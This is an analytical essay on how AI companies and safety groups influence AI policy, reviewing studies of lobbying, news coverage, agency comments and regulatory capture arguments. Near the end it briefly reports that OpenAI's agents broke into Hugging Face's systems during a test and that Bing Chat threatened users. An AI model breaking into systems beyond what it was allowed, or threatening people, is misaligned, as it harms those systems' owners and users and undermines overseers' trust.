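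Many voters also distrusted AI, with two-thirds saying in NBC's exit poll that it would harm society more than help it. Several winning Democrats, including Brown in Ohio, had campaigned against data centres. They would have benefited from both the swing to the Democrats and the distrust of AI, so their victories don't favour one explanation over the other.

Local ballot measures are more informative because they carry no party label. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures. These results are strong evidence of hostility to the buildings, but weak evidence about whether voters fear an AI catastrophe.

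Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on the question asked. HR NEWS notes that in polls before the election, voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their choice. This is compatible with the finding that 56% called AI and data centres at least a major factor, because voters can consider AI important and still rank it below prices or health care.

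## What studies of industry influence have measured

Outside elections, most influence on AI policy produces nothing as easy to count as votes, so researchers have studied it indirectly. They have interviewed people who watch lobbyists at work, coded newspaper articles, counted meetings and analysed written comments to agencies. None of this work measures how much a lobby changed a law.

### Interviews with policy experts

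Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One interviewee worked in Congress and another used to work there. The rest came from universities, research organisations, foundations, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

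Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. One expert said that companies in effect set the agenda for regulation when they announce voluntary safety policies. Interviewees cited direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. In ten, they cited academic capture, meaning industry's influence over universities through funding, jobs and access to computing power, and in nine they described companies that withhold information or release it selectively. They considered donations and gifts important in only four, but the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future started.

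These numbers measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much the channel achieves. The list probably prompted some answers. The interviews also included no company staff. A lobbyist could have described requests that officials ignored, and nobody can judge how well lobbying works without knowing how often it fails.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant to training runs costing a billion dollars. The other thought developers weren't yet seeking such protection because they still had to turn their models into successful products. The second reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now sell their models on a large scale.

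Most interviewees also didn't think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against citing their work as evidence that it had. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, and people who disagree that much about what a law is for will also disagree about whether industry has made it worse.

Wei was a fellow at the RAND Corporation, which paid for the study with gifts from supporters it doesn't name in the study. Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $26 million the year before, some of it for training in technology policy. Nothing suggests that a donor shaped the findings. But the study covers only corporate influence, so it leaves out nonprofits like RAND, whose staff had reportedly drafted parts of President Biden's executive order on AI a few months earlier.

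### Capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to catalogue the industry's methods more completely. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news reports. The team listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events, ignoring existing laws and "playing victim". They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

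The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a set that researchers had collected and shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found these through a Google News search that returned 24,629 results. It kept only those from Reuters, which had the highest reliability rating, then narrowed them by title and took a sample.

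Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appears in 24% and 5%, respectively. These percentages don't measure how common lobbying is, because press reports include only what journalists noticed and thought worth printing. The researchers collected the forum articles because they dealt with regulation and attempts to control the debate about it. A news agency at a summit mostly reports what ministers and executives say in public, while lobbyists prefer to work unobserved.

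The total of 249 also depends heavily on judgement. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases where one of them still found the evidence too weak. This is a reasonable way to improve a list of categories, but two other coders might well have reached a different total.

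Some of the categories stretch the idea of capture. Wei and colleagues require a policy outcome that harms the public, but here a company that breaks copyright law counts even if no official changed anything. The mechanisms include both promoting AI's abilities without evidence and playing down its risks, so an executive could count either for claiming without evidence that AI will soon outsmart everyone or for dismissing the danger.

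Birhane and colleagues are more convincing about the arguments used to justify these tactics, which they found in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Senior officials also complained about red tape, often before calling for deregulation.

The team says it didn't try to measure the extent of capture, but it still urges policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence of the extent or effects of capture, which these articles can't provide.

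### Lobbyists and meetings in the registers

Counts based on official registers don't depend on what journalists find interesting. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the 2023 total. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered over a slightly different period, and found that two-thirds were with companies and trade associations.

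In all these sources, industry had most of the recorded access in Brussels and Washington. The sources show less about what industry asked for, because a register counts companies with opposite aims together. A small European firm that wanted OpenAI to carry more of the legal duties would add to industry's share, and so would Google if it asked for the opposite. A register also doesn't distinguish a ten-minute courtesy call from an afternoon spent on the wording of an article.

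Access on this scale didn't give the companies everything they wanted. At the end of 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, which Google and Microsoft had opposed in 2022. Meeting registers can't show whether the duties would have been stricter if civil society had held 77% of the meetings.

### Footnotes in comments to federal agencies

The most detailed recent study is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), in which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the comments submitted to 40 US agency dockets on AI. A docket is an agency's public file on one proposed rule or request for information. The law scholar Wendy Wagner, who uses the term information capture, has argued that regulated companies can gain control of an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit.

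The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed duplicates, supplementary documents and everything shorter than two pages, which was mostly notes from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find the sources cited in each one. In comments that people had marked by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct.

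Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. In the table, businesses are set at 1.0, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

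| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil-society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little evidence of information capture. They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55% of all self-citations. Trade associations cite many more laws and government documents than businesses do, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

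Because the study adjusts for length, it is a limited test of Wagner's theory. If a company gains its advantage by sending a hundred pages where a charity sends five, comparing comments of equal length hides that advantage. The study also counts only citations as evidence. A developer could report what its own safety tests cost, which an agency may badly want to know, without citing anything. In an earlier survey of 115 former officials of the US environmental agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

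Tran and colleagues call civil-society groups "honest brokers" because they draw on many kinds of sources, and call businesses "issue advocates". Counts of sources aren't enough to justify these labels, because the data don't record what each comment asked for and a group can cite thirty papers that all support one demand.

Public comments are also only one channel, and perhaps a minor one for the largest companies, whose executives may be able to call the White House directly. Many of the 40 dockets have not yet led to a rule, so the researchers couldn't check whether well-sourced comments persuaded anyone. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' mentions of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

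### Undeclared ties among researchers

Universities supplied the most research per comment, but industry funds some of that research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article by 17 academics who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. One of those co-founders, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the group that advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still didn't name them.

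A policymaker should have known about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong, and the other twelve made it too. The Newsom group later favoured new duties for developers, which is hard to explain if it was trying to serve Li's investors.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which for decades used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They place a 2024 letter about SB 1047 from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress beside similarly worded statements against action on smoking and climate change. The comparison shows that the argument is easy to misuse. The cases differ, though, because cancer researchers in 1965 already had patients to study, while the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent hadn't happened.

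The field is also small, and some of its scholars have worked with campaigners. Wei, his co-author Carson Ezell and the three people who wrote the article on evidence had earlier written a paper on AI audits with Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI. Wei and colleagues also thank FLI's Risto Uuk for commenting on their study. These links are public, but they mean several studies of industry influence come from people who already favoured stronger oversight.

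### Whether warnings of catastrophe serve large AI companies

Critics of the safety movement often argue that talk of extinction benefits the companies it seems to accuse. They reason that strict rules burden newcomers more than established firms, and that the heads of the largest developers promoted the warnings that made such rules look necessary. They conclude that those companies got the rules they wanted, which keep competitors out.

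Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, supports the first step with the work of the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson. A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they organise to get it. Millions of people lose from the rule, but each loses too little to fight back. Dickinson argues that technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he would rather have courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury.

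The burden of compliance depends on which companies a law covers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on it and might well go out of business. But the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be less than 1% of revenue. SB 1047 and the EU's rules on systemic risk also exempt most newcomers, through thresholds for computing power or cost.

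The first premise therefore fails for most of the laws that legislators have written about catastrophic risk. It is more plausible for licensing, since a newcomer would need lawyers and contacts in the agency before it could sell anything. It could also become more accurate over time, because smaller companies will eventually cross a computing threshold if computing power gets cheaper and legislators don't raise the threshold.

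Dickinson's theory also doesn't predict what the best-organised companies will ask for, because an incumbent may gain from a rule that hurts its rivals but may gain more from having no rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups besides AI companies that might capture a central regulator to protect their income from AI, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. A teachers' union and the actors' union signed FLI's declaration in March 2026, though publicly supporting a campaign is very different from controlling an agency.

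The second premise is partly true. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the sentence about extinction, and Altman's warnings helped bring him before the Senate. But nonprofits organised both of the 2023 statements, and FLI was campaigning before OpenAI existed. Other large companies opposed the message. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI and that Meta, which also opposed regulation, had thirty lobbyists. Both were established companies with far more to spend than a start-up, so their opposition counts against the view that incumbents as a group wanted strict rules.

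A company can profit from a warning it didn't start. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American ban on alcohol, which churches supported on moral grounds and which made illegal sellers rich. On this view, companies could benefit from the warnings of a group like FLI even if the group is sincere. The comparison works only if the companies gain from the restrictions, as the bootleggers did, but FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop the leading developers from building the product their investors are paying for.

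The third premise fits the record worst. OpenAI asked EU officials not to treat GPT-3 as high-risk, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that the US government had let the industry's expertise lead its safety policy and had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet much of the industry then fought a bill that set basic documentation and review requirements for a narrow class of models.

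OpenAI's documented requests on actual bills, both before and after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, were for fewer duties, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing. This is evidence against one possible defence of the argument, which is that the companies opposed SB 1047 because it exempted their smaller rivals, and that they would have welcomed a licence that everyone needed. Altman's remarks at the hearing are the best evidence for that defence.

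Anthropic fits a milder version of the charge. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic had a safety policy before it helped reshape SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. But OpenAI and Google had such policies too, so the advantage over its main rivals was probably small. Anthropic's motives could also be mixed, since a company may both believe in a rule and benefit from it.

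The companies have influenced existing rules, mostly by making them less demanding and closer to what the companies already do. Most of the experts in the interview study feared this kind of influence, which has little to do with keeping newcomers out.

### "Capture" as an argument against regulation

Companies that want no rules can also benefit from alleging regulatory capture. Voters who distrust large technology companies may turn against a safety law if they hear that these companies are behind it, which helps any large company that opposes the law. Wei and colleagues list accusations that seem to serve the accuser, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's Yann LeCun and Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, all of whom had an interest in open models that strict rules might have restricted. Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped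 make the deregulation of taxis and similar services seem legitimate.

The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* applies the charge of undue influence to safety groups. It cites POLITICO's report on donor-funded advisers in Washington as evidence of "outsized influence", and presents the government's AI safety institutes as a result. Donors did pay for the advisers, but that doesn't show that testing a model for dangerous abilities is a bad idea, and an official might want such tests without having met anyone from the AI safety movement.

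A self-interested accusation can still be correct. Andreessen Horowitz would gain if a licensing law were defeated, but it may be right that licences would protect OpenAI and Google from the start-ups it invests in. Stigler's theory supports that worry regardless of who raises it. The complaint is much weaker against a law that covers only developers with $500 million in revenue. Legislators can check the complaint by asking which companies would bear the costs of a clause and which ones lobbied for it.

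Wei and colleagues think accusations of capture can confuse an ongoing debate. Most federal bills on frontier AI still have no policy outcome to examine.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can also use safety research to keep regulators away. Both researchers have worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was set up to make AI safer. They draw on the law scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that software can reduce the burden a law places on a company. File-sharing networks, for example, used their technical design to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge think safety techniques can have a similar effect on laws that legislators have not yet written.

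Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that promise certain precautions if a test shows that a model has reached a given level of danger. The companies describe their tests as rigorous in these policies, but call the same science immature when governments propose rules. Anthropic wrote of SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI called the science "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Both wanted officials to help develop it. Yew and Judge argue that the extra research makes the voluntary policies look more trustworthy and a binding law look less urgent.

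They see similar tactics in Google's 2021 argument to the EU that open-source software should be outside the AI Act because it was so important to innovation. The final law exempts some of it. They also worry about techniques in which one AI system checks another, since a company could blame the machine when something goes wrong. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, adds that the language of safety can make a harmful product look respectable.

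Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may protect people, whatever else they do. The companies' two descriptions of testing are also less contradictory than they look, because a test can be good enough to justify caution inside a company and still be too unsettled to put in a statute. The company can revise its test next week, while a legislature may take years to change the law. The voluntary policies also made SB 53 easier to draft, since it requires large developers to publish safety plans of the kind that Anthropic and others had already written.

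Even so, the policies let the company decide whether it has kept its promises. OpenAI had such a policy in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Outside evaluators don't always solve the problem. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI safety institute, citing security and intellectual property, often doesn't disclose its results or whether the company acted on them.

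Casper and colleagues offer a practical answer to companies that call the science too immature for legislation. Without first establishing how dangerous a model is, a law can require developers to keep records, report incidents and let outsiders investigate, and these duties would produce the missing evidence. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report, so other researchers couldn't learn which technical and management decisions had led to it.
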